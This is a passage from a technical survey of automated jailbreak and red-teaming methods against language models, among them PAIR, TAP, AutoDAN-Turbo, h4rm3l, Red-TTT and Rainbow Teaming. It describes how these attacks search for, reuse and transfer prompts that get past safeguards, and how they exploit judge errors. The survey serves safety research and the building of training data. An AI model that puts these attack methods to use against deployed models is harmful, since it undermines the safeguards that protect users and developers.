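(The figure of 876 tactics for random composition on Llama-3-70B is probably a slip. Among 876 random draws from 13,311 tactics, one would expect about 28 repeats.)

Feedback clearly raises the success rate. Across the three targets, the aggressive setting multiplied random composition's rate by 2.3 to 5.1, and the cautious setting raised it by 35% to 77%. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled the rate on all three targets, which is true only of the aggressive setting.

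Coverage improved much less than the number of successes. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting had 3,624 more successes than random composition but broke only 188 more requests, averaging more than four successes for each request it broke. The cautious setting had far fewer successes than the aggressive one but broke 457 more requests than random composition. If a developer kept just one success per request, the cautious setting would supply 1,321 attacks, the aggressive one 1,052 and random composition 864. The aggressive setting would then supply only about a fifth more attacks than random composition, though it had about five times as many successes.

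The aggressive setting's attacks also grew more alike as the run went on. On Mistral-7B, the average similarity between requests rose from 0.147 among the first 500 successes to 0.332 by the end. Under the cautious setting, it rose only from 0.152 to 0.158. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting's attacks became more similar earlier in the run, and then their similarity levelled off.

Most of the narrowing affected requests. A purely random set of 4,500 combinations would contain about 4,300 different requests and 3,800 different tactics, while the aggressive setting's 4,500 successes on Llama-3-70B used 1,052 requests and 2,933 tactics. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets are guarded against particular kinds of request more than against particular tactics. If so, the network has learned more about which requests to choose than about which tactics to disguise them with. The tactic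 counts also overstate variety somewhat. The list has 13,311 entries, but WildTeaming found only 5,688 clusters, so many entries are presumably versions of the same idea.

Adding tactics improved the trade-off between the number of successes and the variety of requests. With three tactics per attack, the aggressive setting had 5,414 successes on Mistral-7B from 3,663 distinct requests, compared with 2,503 successes from 2,387 requests for random composition. That is slightly fewer successes than with one tactic, but more distinct requests than even the cautious setting found. On Llama-3.3-70B, successes fell more sharply, from 5,579 to 3,711, while the number of distinct requests rose from 1,900 to 2,725. Random composition did not benefit from the extra tactics.

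*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when fine-tuning the attacker model itself, Gemma 3 27B (2025), on prompts that had worked, and also found a simple way to reduce it. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate against Llama 3.1 8B (2024) from 21.1% to 56.2%, but the number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successes fell from 196 to 182. Removing near-duplicates from the successful prompts before fine-tuning gave a success rate of 52.5% and raised the number of topics to 346. Adaptive Instruction Composition has no comparable step, since its blocklist catches only exact repeats.

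### What the network learns

The choice of embedding model made a large difference. Zymet and colleagues compared SBERT, their usual model, with BERT, the older language model it derives from. SBERT's contrastive training pulls sentences with similar meanings together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Without that training, BERT may place two requests about the same subject far apart. On Mistral-7B, the aggressive setting learned faster and reached a higher success rate with SBERT embeddings than with BERT embeddings extracted in either of two ways. Compressing the embeddings to 10 numbers also worked better than compressing them to 50, probably because the network needs fewer results to learn from a smaller input.

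By contrast, the details of the bandit mattered little. Replacing Thompson sampling with another standard rule, which adds a fixed bonus for uncertainty instead of drawing at random, gave a success rate of about 75% by the end of the run, against about 78% for Thompson sampling with λ = 0.01. These rates are higher than the averages over whole runs because they leave out the early learning. A second hidden layer didn't help, and neither did raising the number of candidates from 500 to 1,000 or 1,500. Even on Llama-3-70B, where random composition succeeds 8.8% of the time, a pool of 500 should already contain about 44 combinations that would work, so the difficulty is in recognising them.

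Some of what the network learns applies to other models. The researchers trained it against one target and then ran it on another for 5,000 attempts without further training.

| Trained on → tested on | Cautious | Aggressive | Random on the same target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B → Mistral-7B | 31.2% | 55.5% | 25.2% |
| Mistral-7B → Llama-3-70B | 18.4% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

Transferred predictions beat random composition every time. In one case they also beat training on the target itself, Llama-3-70B, where the cautious setting had reached only 15.5%. That comparison favours transfer, because a transferred network starts out trained, while the 15.5% includes thousands of attempts made while the network was still learning.

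The aggressive setting kept nearly all its success when moved from Llama-3-70B to Mistral-7B, where a network trained on Mistral-7B itself had averaged 56.7%. In the other direction, the success rate fell from 45.0% to 25.4%. This is probably because most attacks that get past the better-defended model also get past the weaker one, while Mistral-7B has many weaknesses that Llama-3-70B doesn't share. Zymet and colleagues note that training on an easy target can still nearly triple the success rate on a hard one, which helps when successes on the hard target are too rare to learn from.

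### Is the random baseline strong enough?

The random runs did not use WildTeaming's strongest configuration. Neither method used the low-risk pruner, which discards attacks that became harmless when rewritten, because the pruner relies on a classifier that WildTeaming's developers trained in-house. WildTeaming's main tests also gave every attack a fixed tactic that supplies an opening for the target's answer, and the random runs did not.

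Both methods were run without these parts, but random composition may lose more from it, because the network can learn to avoid combinations that tend to come out harmless, which is some of the pruner's job. *WildTeaming at Scale* gives a rough idea of the loss. On Vicuna-7B (2023), a success took 2.95 tries on average with the off-topic pruner alone and 2.46 with both pruners, which suggests a success rate about a fifth higher. The same improvement here would lift random composition from 25% to 30% on Mistral-7B and from 8.8% to 10.5% on Llama-3-70B, still below the cautious setting on both. The fixed tactic mattered more, since a success took 3.42 tries without it instead of 2.46. With both parts restored, random composition might roughly match the cautious setting's published rates, though the cautious setting would presumably improve as well. Neither change comes close to explaining the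 aggressive setting's lead.

The judge is a more serious worry because the network learns only from its verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If a fraction α of answers are truly harmful, the measured success rate will be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that Llama Guard 2 flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. Random composition's measured success rate of 8.8% on Llama-3-70B would then correspond to a true rate of about 4.5%, and more than half of its recorded successes would be false alarms.

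Random composition produces false alarms only by chance. A learning system can end up producing more of them, because a type of request that reliably triggers false alarms looks exactly like a weakness in the target. Chouldechova and colleagues warn more generally that a judge's error rate can differ between attack methods, so using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between them.

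The successful requests give some reason for concern because many were about health. Under the cautious setting on Llama-3-70B, 23.6% were about mental health and 14.5% were medical misinformation. The aggressive setting concentrated on health even more. In one of the paper's examples, the target says that regular exercise can replace therapy, which is bad advice but much less harmful than the worst content in the dataset. Zymet and colleagues don't report how often the targets would have answered the same requests without any tactic, so some of these successes may not have needed a jailbreak. The network could be finding real gaps in the targets' training, topics where the judge is stricter than the targets, or both. Having people read a sample of successes from each method would help determine which.

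### The HarmBench result

The 100% success rate on HarmBench mentioned earlier is for 400 behaviours on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3-70B, the system succeeded on 93.4% of them. The researchers first trained the network for 10,000 attempts on WildTeaming's requests, then froze it. For each behaviour, the network chose the best of 500 randomly drawn tactics, up to 150 times, until HarmBench's classifier judged an answer harmful. The best rival tested was AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies from successful attacks. It scored 97.6% on Mistral-7B and 67.2% on Llama-3-70B.

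If each of the 150 attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^150, or more than 99.9%. Real behaviours aren't equally easy to elicit, but if attempts succeeded 5% of the time for 93.4% of them and never for the rest, the system would still score about 93.4%. So the score mostly measures how many behaviours are close to impossible to elicit, and is weak evidence of how well the network chooses.

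A fair test would give random composition the same 150 attempts, but neither the paper nor its appendices report one. WildTeaming's experiments suggest that random composition would do well, since it succeeded on 95.0% of 159 behaviours on Mistral-7B, with an average of 2.37 tries. Those behaviours were all plain harmful requests, while the 400 also include copyright tests and requests with background text. When a new attack method is judged by its best result in many tries, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing it with an even simpler baseline, which repeats the plain request the same number of times.

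The rivals' scores come from *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used a different test procedure. AutoDAN-Turbo also had up to 150 attempts, but it stopped when its own scoring model rated an answer highly, and HarmBench's classifier then judged the outcome. Zymet and colleagues' system used HarmBench's classifier after every attempt, so it couldn't stop on an answer that the classifier would reject. But AutoDAN-Turbo had the advantage of having practised on the HarmBench behaviours before the test, while the network had trained only on other requests.

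PAIR's scores show how much such details matter. In the table from Liu and colleagues, PAIR succeeds on 52.5% of behaviours on Mistral-7B. Plain requests with no attack already score 46.3% in the same table. In WildTeaming's experiments, PAIR succeeds on 95.6%. WildTeaming attributes the difference mainly to the model that chooses which of PAIR's attacks to submit, which was much less accurate in HarmBench's original tests.

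Hu and colleagues used brute force to break all 200 HarmBench behaviours they tested on another target, Llama-3-8B (2024), where AutoDAN-Turbo broke 62%. For each behaviour, they had Gemma 3 27B write 1,000 attacks from a simple prompt, without showing it any earlier results. They tried every attack five times on each of two smaller stand-in models and sent the 30 that worked most often to the real target. The method does use results, but only to choose among finished attacks. This version of the problem was easy, because one stand-in was Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the target. Even so, the experiment shows that an attacker that doesn't learn from earlier results can get a perfect score if it makes enough attempts.

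### From successful attacks to a safer model

Zymet and colleagues present the system as a way to produce training data suited to a particular model's weaknesses, but they didn't train a model on its attacks, so they didn't test whether training on the successful ones would make a target safer. They found that the network produces more successes than random composition in the same number of attempts and about the same time, using 70 to 120 GPU-hours per run.

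It isn't obvious that learned combinations would be better for safety training than random ones. A model trained on WildJailbreak's random combinations became much more resistant, although nobody had checked whether they worked on that model. This suggests that random composition's 9,124 failures on Llama-3-70B may still be useful for training, and that a comparison that counts only successes undervalues them. The advantage of the learned choice should be greatest in training methods that discard prompts the target already handles well, as the Qwen researchers did with most of WildJailbreak. It should also grow as targets improve, since random composition's success rate could then fall so low that 10,000 attempts yield only a few useful examples.

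The successful attacks from the aggressive setting could also skew the training. Thousands of attacks on health topics might teach a model to refuse ordinary medical questions, unless the developer added harmless questions on the same topics. Since the system records which requests and tactics it used, a developer could at least cap the number of attacks per topic before training.

Hu and colleagues then trained the target, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to refuse the attacks they had found. After two rounds, the success rate of their untuned attacker fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. When they fine-tuned the attacker again after each round, using its results against the updated target, its success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and its successful attacks covered almost as many topics as before.

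## h4rm3l and AutoDAN-Turbo: reusing attacks and strategies that worked

Adaptive Instruction Composition learns which known ingredients to combine. Other methods guided by results use earlier attacks to write new ones, and they differ in what they store and how long they keep it. PAIR and its successor TAP keep a record of the attempts on one request, then discard it. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a lasting library of strategies described in words. h4rm3l stores complete attacks as short programs. Red-TTT, published in 2026, stores what it learns in the attacker model's weights, but resets them for each request.

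### PAIR and TAP: a fresh start for each request

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, in which the attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and the judge's verdict, and tries again. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, each at most three prompts long, and stops at the first success. It starts the next request with an empty history.

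Refinement contributes less than this description suggests. When Chao and colleagues let conversations run to 12 prompts, most successes came from the first or second. In conversations of more than 50 prompts, the attacker got stuck repeating itself. With many short conversations, PAIR is close to repeated sampling with a little feedback. It also relies heavily on role play. With Mixtral-8×7B attacking Vicuna-13B (both 2023), PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 behaviours, and the role-play instructions alone were enough for 82 of those 88.

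*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which adds a selection step. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of each remaining prompt. A second model discards variations that no longer match the original request, the target answers the rest, and TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts. On 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo (2023), TAP succeeded on 84% with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1.

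Mehrotra and colleagues also removed the two additions one at a time. Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. With one variation per round instead of four, success fell to 48%, even though they ran that version 40 times on each request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. Choosing among several drafts apparently helped more than showing the attacker its past failures. But TAP keeps its best prompts only until the request is finished. If TAP needs 40 queries to find that fictional framing gets the target to reveal the number 7, it has to find this again when the next request asks for the number 8.

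### AutoDAN-Turbo: a library of strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo tries to avoid that repetition. It starts with 50 practice requests and no strategies, and logs every prompt, answer and score. It then draws pairs of attempts from the log. If one scored higher, a language model compares the prompts and records what seems to have made the difference, with a name, a short definition and an example. Liu and colleagues define a strategy as whatever added text raises the score.

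The library stores each strategy under the target's response to the weaker prompt, so retrieval depends on how the target responds. Suppose a plain request for the number 7 drew a polite refusal and scored 1, and a version with fictional framing scored 9. When the target later refuses a different request in similar words, the system retrieves that entry, with its gain of 8 points. If the best gain is above 5, the system tells the attacker to use that strategy directly. If it is between 2 and 5, the system gives the attacker several strategies to combine. If it is below 2, the system tells the attacker to avoid the retrieved strategies and invent a new one.

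The written explanation is the weak point, because two prompts usually differ in several ways and comparing one pair can't establish which difference mattered. WildTeaming has a similar problem, since it credits every tactic in a successful prompt. AutoDAN-Turbo at least has the score gains from later attempts, which can show that a supposed strategy doesn't help.

The number of strategies AutoDAN-Turbo found depended on the attacker model. It found 73 with Gemma-7B (2024), 56 with Llama-3-70B (2024) and 21 with Llama-2-7B (2023). These counts don't measure coverage, because the model that wrote the descriptions also classified strategies as new. The larger library wasn't more successful, either. Across eight targets, the average success rate per behaviour on HarmBench was 56.4% with Gemma's 73 strategies and 57.7% with Llama-3-70B's 56.

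In one experiment, after the system had gone 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy, Liu and colleagues added seven from published papers. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker and GPT-4 Turbo (2023) as the target, the library grew from 56 strategies to 70, an increase of twice the seven they had added, and the success rate rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. The search had therefore stopped finding new strategies while there were still more to find, which is a limitation for anyone who hopes to learn a model's weaknesses from search alone.

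### How well the strategies transfer

To test whether strategies transfer, Liu and colleagues took the 21 that Llama-2-7B had found by attacking itself and gave them to other attackers to use on other targets. The table shows the success rate per behaviour with Gemma-7B as the attacker. In the middle column, the system could add new strategies to the original 21.

| Target | 21 borrowed strategies | Borrowed strategies plus new ones | Gemma's own 73 strategies |
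|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 33.0% | 34.1% | 36.6% |
| Llama-2-70B (2023) | 42.6% | 43.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 50.6% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-70B (2024) | 56.8% | 59.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemini Pro (2023) | 62.2% | 64.4% | 66.3% |

The borrowed strategies did at least 84% as well as Gemma's own on every target. In a separate test, success with Gemma's own strategies fell by less than 4% on requests from outside HarmBench. However, these figures don't include a run with an empty library, so we can't tell how much of the success comes from the strategies and how much from giving the attacker up to 150 tries. The choice of attacker clearly matters, because with the same 21 strategies against Gemini Pro, Llama-2-7B succeeded on 48.0% of behaviours and Llama-3-70B on 64.4%.

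With a finished library and Gemma as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo's successful attacks took 6.7 queries on average, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. That average excludes building the library, which included five passes through 400 behaviours with up to 150 tries each, or as many as 300,000 queries. *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method can also query the target less but use more tokens on planning, so it counts every token that any model reads or writes during an attack and reports the resources used in development separately.

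### h4rm3l: attacks as programs

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) stores each attack as a short program that chains text transformations, such as translating the request, rephrasing it or placing it in a role-play template. The same program can take any request as input, such as "reveal the number 7", so its success rate is an average over requests, whereas each of PAIR's prompts belongs to one request.

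The search starts from a pool of 22 existing attacks. Each round picks 15 programs from the pool as examples, and a language model writes 20 new ones. The system tries each valid program on five harmful requests and adds it to the pool if its success rate beats the pool's average. A round therefore needs at most 100 answers from the target model.

Doumbouya and colleagues compared three ways to pick the 15 examples:

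- The random version gives every program in the pool the same chance.
- The score-based bandit favours programs that succeeded more often in their own test.
- The offspring-based bandit favours programs that have served as examples for successful new attacks.

The score-based version draws a random value for each program from a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. For a program with success rate *s* in round *t*, the distribution is Beta(λ*ts*, λ*t*(1 − *s*)), which has mean *s* and a spread that shrinks as *t* grows. If *s* is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.20 when λ*t* is 5 and about 0.07 when λ*t* is 50. Early rounds therefore use a wide mix of examples, while later rounds favor programs with high success rates.

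This differs from the Thompson sampling in Adaptive Instruction Composition because the spread shrinks with the round number, even though the system never retests a program. A program that scored well by chance on its five requests keeps its high score, and the bandit treats that score as more certain without any new evidence. The offspring-based version does gather evidence as it runs, but it gives all 15 examples equal credit for every attack written in that round, including examples that contributed nothing.

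### What the bandit comparison isolates

With GPT-4o (2024) as the target, both bandits beat random choice, and the score-based one improved fastest. By round 10, after at most 1,000 answers from the target, the score-based bandit's 20 best attacks averaged a success rate above 80%. Doumbouya and colleagues plot the random version's results as a curve but don't give the figures.

The 80% is probably too high, because each score comes from only five requests. Suppose a search had produced 200 attacks, each with a true success rate of 50%. By luck alone, about six would succeed on all five requests and another 31 on four, so the best 20 would average about 86%. This inflation affects all three versions, so their ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves. Luck doesn't fully explain the best attacks' success, since one of them succeeded against GPT-4o 94% of the time on a larger test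 of 50 requests. The judge adds further noise, as it agreed with the human consensus on 78% of a sample of 122 answers.

The comparison is still useful because the three versions share a target, judge, starting pool, program-writing model and budget per round. They differ only in how they choose examples, so any difference in their results must come from that choice or from chance. Comparing whole systems such as WildTeaming and PAIR can't isolate the effect of one choice, because they differ in too many ways.

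h4rm3l's random version also uses results, so it differs from random composition. It adds only above-average attacks to the pool, which improves its examples over time. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of choosing carefully among attacks that have already passed a test. Measuring the benefit of using results at all would require a fourth version that added every valid program to the pool, whatever its score. Zymet and colleagues come closer to that comparison, since their random runs ignored results entirely. The h4rm3l comparison also measures the success of the top 20 attacks, not how many kinds of weakness they reveal.

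The building blocks also mattered. When Doumbouya and colleagues removed the specialised transformations and left only two general-purpose ones, the top 20 averaged less than 70% even after 80 rounds. Like AutoDAN-Turbo, h4rm3l benefited from human knowledge that its search didn't easily replace.

h4rm3l's finished attacks tended to be specific to their targets. The ten best attacks on Llama-3-70B didn't transfer to Llama-3-8B, although the best attacks on each of the six models tested worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies seem to transfer better, as one would expect of general descriptions, but this may be partly because its attacker writes new prompts for each target and gets many tries.

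### Red-TTT: learning during the attack

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker gets feedback on its failures, but its weights never change. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Red-TTT*, which splits a budget of 120 prompts per behaviour into 15 rounds of eight. After each round, it updates a small set of extra weights in the attacker to make prompts like the best ones more likely. It also trains on a few of the best earlier prompts, and it resets the extra weights to zero when the behaviour changes.

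One successful prompt is enough to break a behaviour, so Red-TTT's update focuses on the best prompts, and more so in later rounds. Suppose four prompts score 0, 0, 2 and 3. Standard reinforcement learning makes the last two more likely because both score above average, and Red-TTT does the same in early rounds. In later rounds, it can make only the top prompt more likely and the other three less likely. This narrowing would probably cause mode collapse in an attacker meant to produce varied data, but here it lasts for only one behaviour.

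The comparison with extra sampling is well controlled, because both versions start with the same attacker, based on Qwen2.5-7B (2024), and get 120 prompts per behaviour. Only Red-TTT updates the attacker's weights. Hu, Li and colleagues tested three ways of writing attacks against four targets: Llama-3-8B (2024), gpt-oss-20b (2025), GPT-4.1 mini (2025) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026). On average, sampling alone succeeded on 55.9% of 200 HarmBench behaviours and Red-TTT on 72.4%. Red-TTT was ahead in all 12 combinations, by 9 to 23 percentage points. In the simplest setup against Llama-3-8B, the unchanged attacker needed about 17 times as many samples to match it.

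The budget counts only the prompts written, so the comparison leaves out the extra computation Red-TTT uses to update weights. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In the same simple setup, it scored 66.0% against 49.0% for sampling, but most single changes to the design, such as using the standard update rule or fewer, larger rounds, lowered its score to between 46% and 56%. The reward uses the same classifier as the final test, which could have inflated the results, but an independent judge also ranked Red-TTT first.

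PAIR and TAP did far worse than plain sampling, averaging about 14% and 15% with the same number of prompts. A 7-billion-parameter attacker may be poor at learning from a record of its failures. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 27.0% of behaviours against Llama-3-8B in this study, compared with more than 60% in its own paper. The two studies used different attackers and success criteria, so this isn't a failed replication, but it shows that a method's published success rate is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

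### From these attacks to training data

None of the five teams reports training a target model on its attacks. Chao and colleagues list fine-tuning data as future work for PAIR, and Mehrotra and colleagues suggest using TAP to write prompts for safety training. Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo only as an attack, and Hu, Li and colleagues did the same with Red-TTT. Doumbouya and colleagues released 15,891 h4rm3l attacks, partly to help developers build safety filters, and warn that such filters might refuse requests they shouldn't. The closest evidence comes from the *Reasoned Safety Alignment* experiments, which included PAIR's attacks in a training mixture but didn't isolate PAIR's contribution.

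PAIR and TAP stop at one success per request, so thousands of training examples would require thousands of searches. A single stored h4rm3l program can disguise thousands of requests with almost no computation. It also works on harmless requests, so it could supply benign look-alikes like those in WildJailbreak.

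## Rainbow Teaming: keeping the best attack of each kind

A new attack only has to beat the average to join h4rm3l's pool, so the pool can fill up with versions of one good idea. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sorting attacks into kinds and comparing each attack only with others of its kind. The search ends with a grid of 100 prompts, each the best it found of its kind.

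### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another, whereas most optimisation methods look for a single best one. Rainbow Teaming builds on a 2015 version called MAP-Elites, which divides the possible solutions into a grid of cells, known as an archive, and stores the best solution found so far in each cell.

The doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes an earlier use of the idea to find weaknesses in a football-playing AI. The grid divided the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position, and the search looked in each cell for situations that a reference player handled better than the AI did. The AI was otherwise very strong, but the search found situations where it scored own goals or passed to players who were clearly offside.

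For language models, the grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, and ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and hypotheticals. Each step of the search works like this:

1. The system picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
2. The attacker model, Llama 2 70B (2023), rewrites the prompt to fit the destination's risk category and then rewrites it again to fit the attack style.
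3. If the new wording is too close to the original, the system discards it.
4. Otherwise the target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew.
5. If the judge finds the new answer more harmful, the new prompt takes the cell and the system deletes the old one. An empty cell accepts any newcomer.

As a harmless example, suppose the rows of the grid are secret numbers. A stored role-play prompt gets the target to reveal the number 7, and the system picks the cell for the number 8 and misspellings as the destination. The attacker model changes the 7 to an 8, then rewrites the request with misspellings. The system compares the result only with the best misspelled request for the number 8, and the original prompt stays in its own cell. Samvelyan and colleagues call stored prompts "stepping stones" because an attack that works for one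 kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another.

Rainbow Teaming strongly favors weak cells. The chance of choosing a cell is proportional to e^(−*F*/0.1), where *F* is the probability, according to Llama Guard, that the cell's current answer is unsafe. A cell at 0.2 is therefore about 1,100 times as likely to be chosen as a cell at 0.9. (The published pseudocode leaves out the minus sign, but the text makes the intention clear.) Favoring weak cells is close to the strategy of leaving each kind of attack after one success, and it has the same drawback that cells where nothing works keep using up attempts.

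### Why the judge compares answers

The judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares two answers and picks the more harmful one. It does this several times with the order swapped, because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with Llama Guard's score, so that a new prompt won its cell if its answer scored higher. The resulting attacks succeeded more often than the normal method's when measured by Llama Guard, but less often when measured by GPT-4, so the search was partly exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. The scores also soon reached their maximum of 1, after which hardly any new prompt could win a cell. The judge avoids this limit because it compares two answers instead of scoring them, so the search can keep replacing successful attacks with ones that draw more harmful answers.

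### What the archive loses

Each cell keeps one prompt and its answer. If two quite different role-play prompts both work for fraud, the search deletes the one that gets the less harmful answer, even though a developer would want to train on both. The archive also can't store attacks whose style isn't among the ten. Rainbow Teaming lists the fixed categories as a limitation and suggests archives that add categories as the search discovers new attacks.

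A full grid doesn't guarantee 100 different attacks. The system assigns each prompt to the cell the attacker model was told to target, without checking that the prompt belongs there. The categories also overlap, so one effective wording can fill many cells with only the subject changed.

The similarity filter in step 3 is meant to prevent this. With it, Samvelyan reports a 92% success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B (2023) and a self-BLEU of 0.42 out of 1. Without it, success rose to 99%, but self-BLEU rose to 0.79. The filter therefore makes the prompts much more varied while lowering the success rate by seven points, and it discards only about 24% of the rewritten prompts. But it compares each prompt only with its parent, so it can't stop two descendants of the same prompt from resembling each other.

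### Success per cell

After 2,000 rounds, 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on Llama 2-chat 7B, and about the same share worked on Llama 3-Instruct 8B (2024). On Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B (both 2023), the figure was 98%. These rates are the share of cells where the prompt kept in them works, not success rates per attempt or per behaviour.

Each round handles a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run produces at least 32,000 candidates, or 320 per cell on average. About 240 of those 320 pass the filter. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, 91% of the cells would have a working attack, so a success rate above 90% per cell is possible even when very few individual attempts succeed.

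The judges used for these figures agree reasonably well with people. Four of the researchers labelled 100 answers and found 70% of them harmful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. The choice of judge matters far more for narrower goals. When the researchers aimed the search at the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, another public list, it succeeded on 41 according to Llama Guard but 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, using the same attacker model, succeeded on 11 and 1 respectively.

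### Reusing attacks or starting afresh

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether the stored prompts help the search. In their "no stepping stones" control, the attacker model gets no stored prompts. It writes a new prompt for a risk category and then applies an attack style. This is their closest experiment to random composition, but it still uses results to keep the winner in each cell and to favour weak cells. In another control, the attacker model rewrites stored prompts but never moves them to a different cell.

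Rainbow Teaming beat both controls on Llama 2-chat 7B, so rewriting alone doesn't explain its success, and moving attacks between cells seems to help. The paper plots these success rates as curves without exact numbers, but it gives numbers for a similar experiment with trivia. That experiment searched for questions that Llama 2-chat 7B got wrong and a larger model got right, using a grid of topics, question lengths and question words.

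| Trivia search | Average score | Cells filled | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites stored questions | 0.91 | 97% | 0.50 |
| Writes new questions each time | 0.79 | 90% | 0.60 |

(A question scores 1 if it meets the goal and 0.1 if the search keeps it only as a stepping stone.)

The new questions were more repetitive, which is surprising because they weren't derived from one another. A language model given the same instructions repeatedly probably produces the same few ideas, while stored questions give it different starting points.

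The control in the safety experiment had only ten styles and used one at a time, while WildTeaming combines several tactics from a stock of thousands. The control's worse result is therefore good evidence for reusing stored prompts when there are few tactics, but weak evidence against randomly combining tactics from a large stock.

### Training Llama 2 on the archives

To test the attacks as training data, the researchers ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They used 12 archives for training and kept 3 for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on these prompts and refusals.

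Samvelyan reports that the success rate of the 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. The researchers then ran the whole search again on the trained model, and it ended with a success rate of 39%. (In a July 2024 version of the paper, the held-out figure was 2.6% and the new search did about half as well as the original one.)

The attack success rate was 0.3% on the held-out prompts and 39% in the repeated search, partly because the held-out prompts share a style that the model had just learned to refuse. They came from the same attacker model, grid and instructions as the training prompts. They also can't change when the trained model refuses, and the search had selected them because they worked on the model before training. The repeated search makes tens of thousands of new attempts and keeps whatever works on the trained model, much as a persistent attacker would.

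Attacks selected for one model also work less often on others, even without safety training. Prompts that the search found on the 7B version of Llama 2-chat worked 86% of the time when the researchers retried them on that model, but 46% of the time on the 13B version and 53% on the 70B version, with four tries each. Fine-tuning changes a model less than swapping it for another, and 0.3% is far below 46%, so the training clearly had a large effect. But some of the fall in the held-out figure may have occurred because the attacks were selected for the model before it changed.

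Even the repeated search isn't the hardest possible test, because it uses the same ten styles and attacker model as the training data. The success rate of PAIR, an attack from outside the training data, also fell from 14% to 0% after training, although it was low to begin with.

A bigger worry is over-refusal. The training set contained only harmful prompts and refusals, and training on that kind of data led to heavy over-refusal in the WildJailbreak experiments. General ability barely changed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 22.4% to 21.9%, and a helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. Neither test measures whether the model had started to refuse harmless role play, so part of the improvement may come from a tendency to refuse any prompt in the ten styles. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest mixing in helpful examples but leave that to future work.

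The experiment also lacks a comparison with randomly generated training data. The researchers could have trained a second model on prompts from the control that ignores stored prompts, then run the same search against both models. As it stands, the experiment shows that training on Rainbow Teaming's prompts makes a model more robust to Rainbow Teaming, but not whether the search was necessary. Training on WildJailbreak's random combinations also worked well against attacks of the same kind.

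### RainbowPlus: many prompts in each cell

A Rainbow Teaming run typically took around two days on a large cluster, which is a lot of computing for 100 prompts. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt for which the judge, Llama Guard 3 1B (2024), estimates a probability above 0.6 that the answer is unsafe. Each cell can therefore hold several prompts, and those that aren't the best can still serve as parents for later attacks.

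On Ministral-8B (2024), this produced an average of 10,418 prompts per run, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100. Dang and colleagues describe the two methods' prompts as comparably varied, with both scoring about 0.84 on 1 minus self-BLEU. But they computed the score for a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, because self-BLEU is slow to compute on large sets. The score therefore doesn't cover the thousands of extra prompts, which are the method's main advantage for training. Their similarity filter works on each new batch, so near-copies from different batches could build up in the same cell.

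The version with one prompt per cell allows a closer comparison of success rates. Starting from one set of seed prompts, it succeeded with 95.55% of its prompts on Ministral-8B, against 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. With another set, on Gemma-2-9B (2024), the rates were 89.04% and 2.84%. Rainbow Teaming exceeded 90% on every target in its own paper. These experiments used a much smaller attacker model, Qwen2.5-3B (2024), and half as many rounds, which may explain its much lower rates here.

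RainbowPlus also brings back the kind of score that the earlier search exploited. A threshold should reduce the risk of exploitation, because raising a prompt's score from 0.7 to 0.99 gives it no advantage. However, the best-prompt version selects the highest scores, and the final judge was a larger Llama Guard model, which may share some of the smaller one's mistakes.

### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming: attackers that specialise

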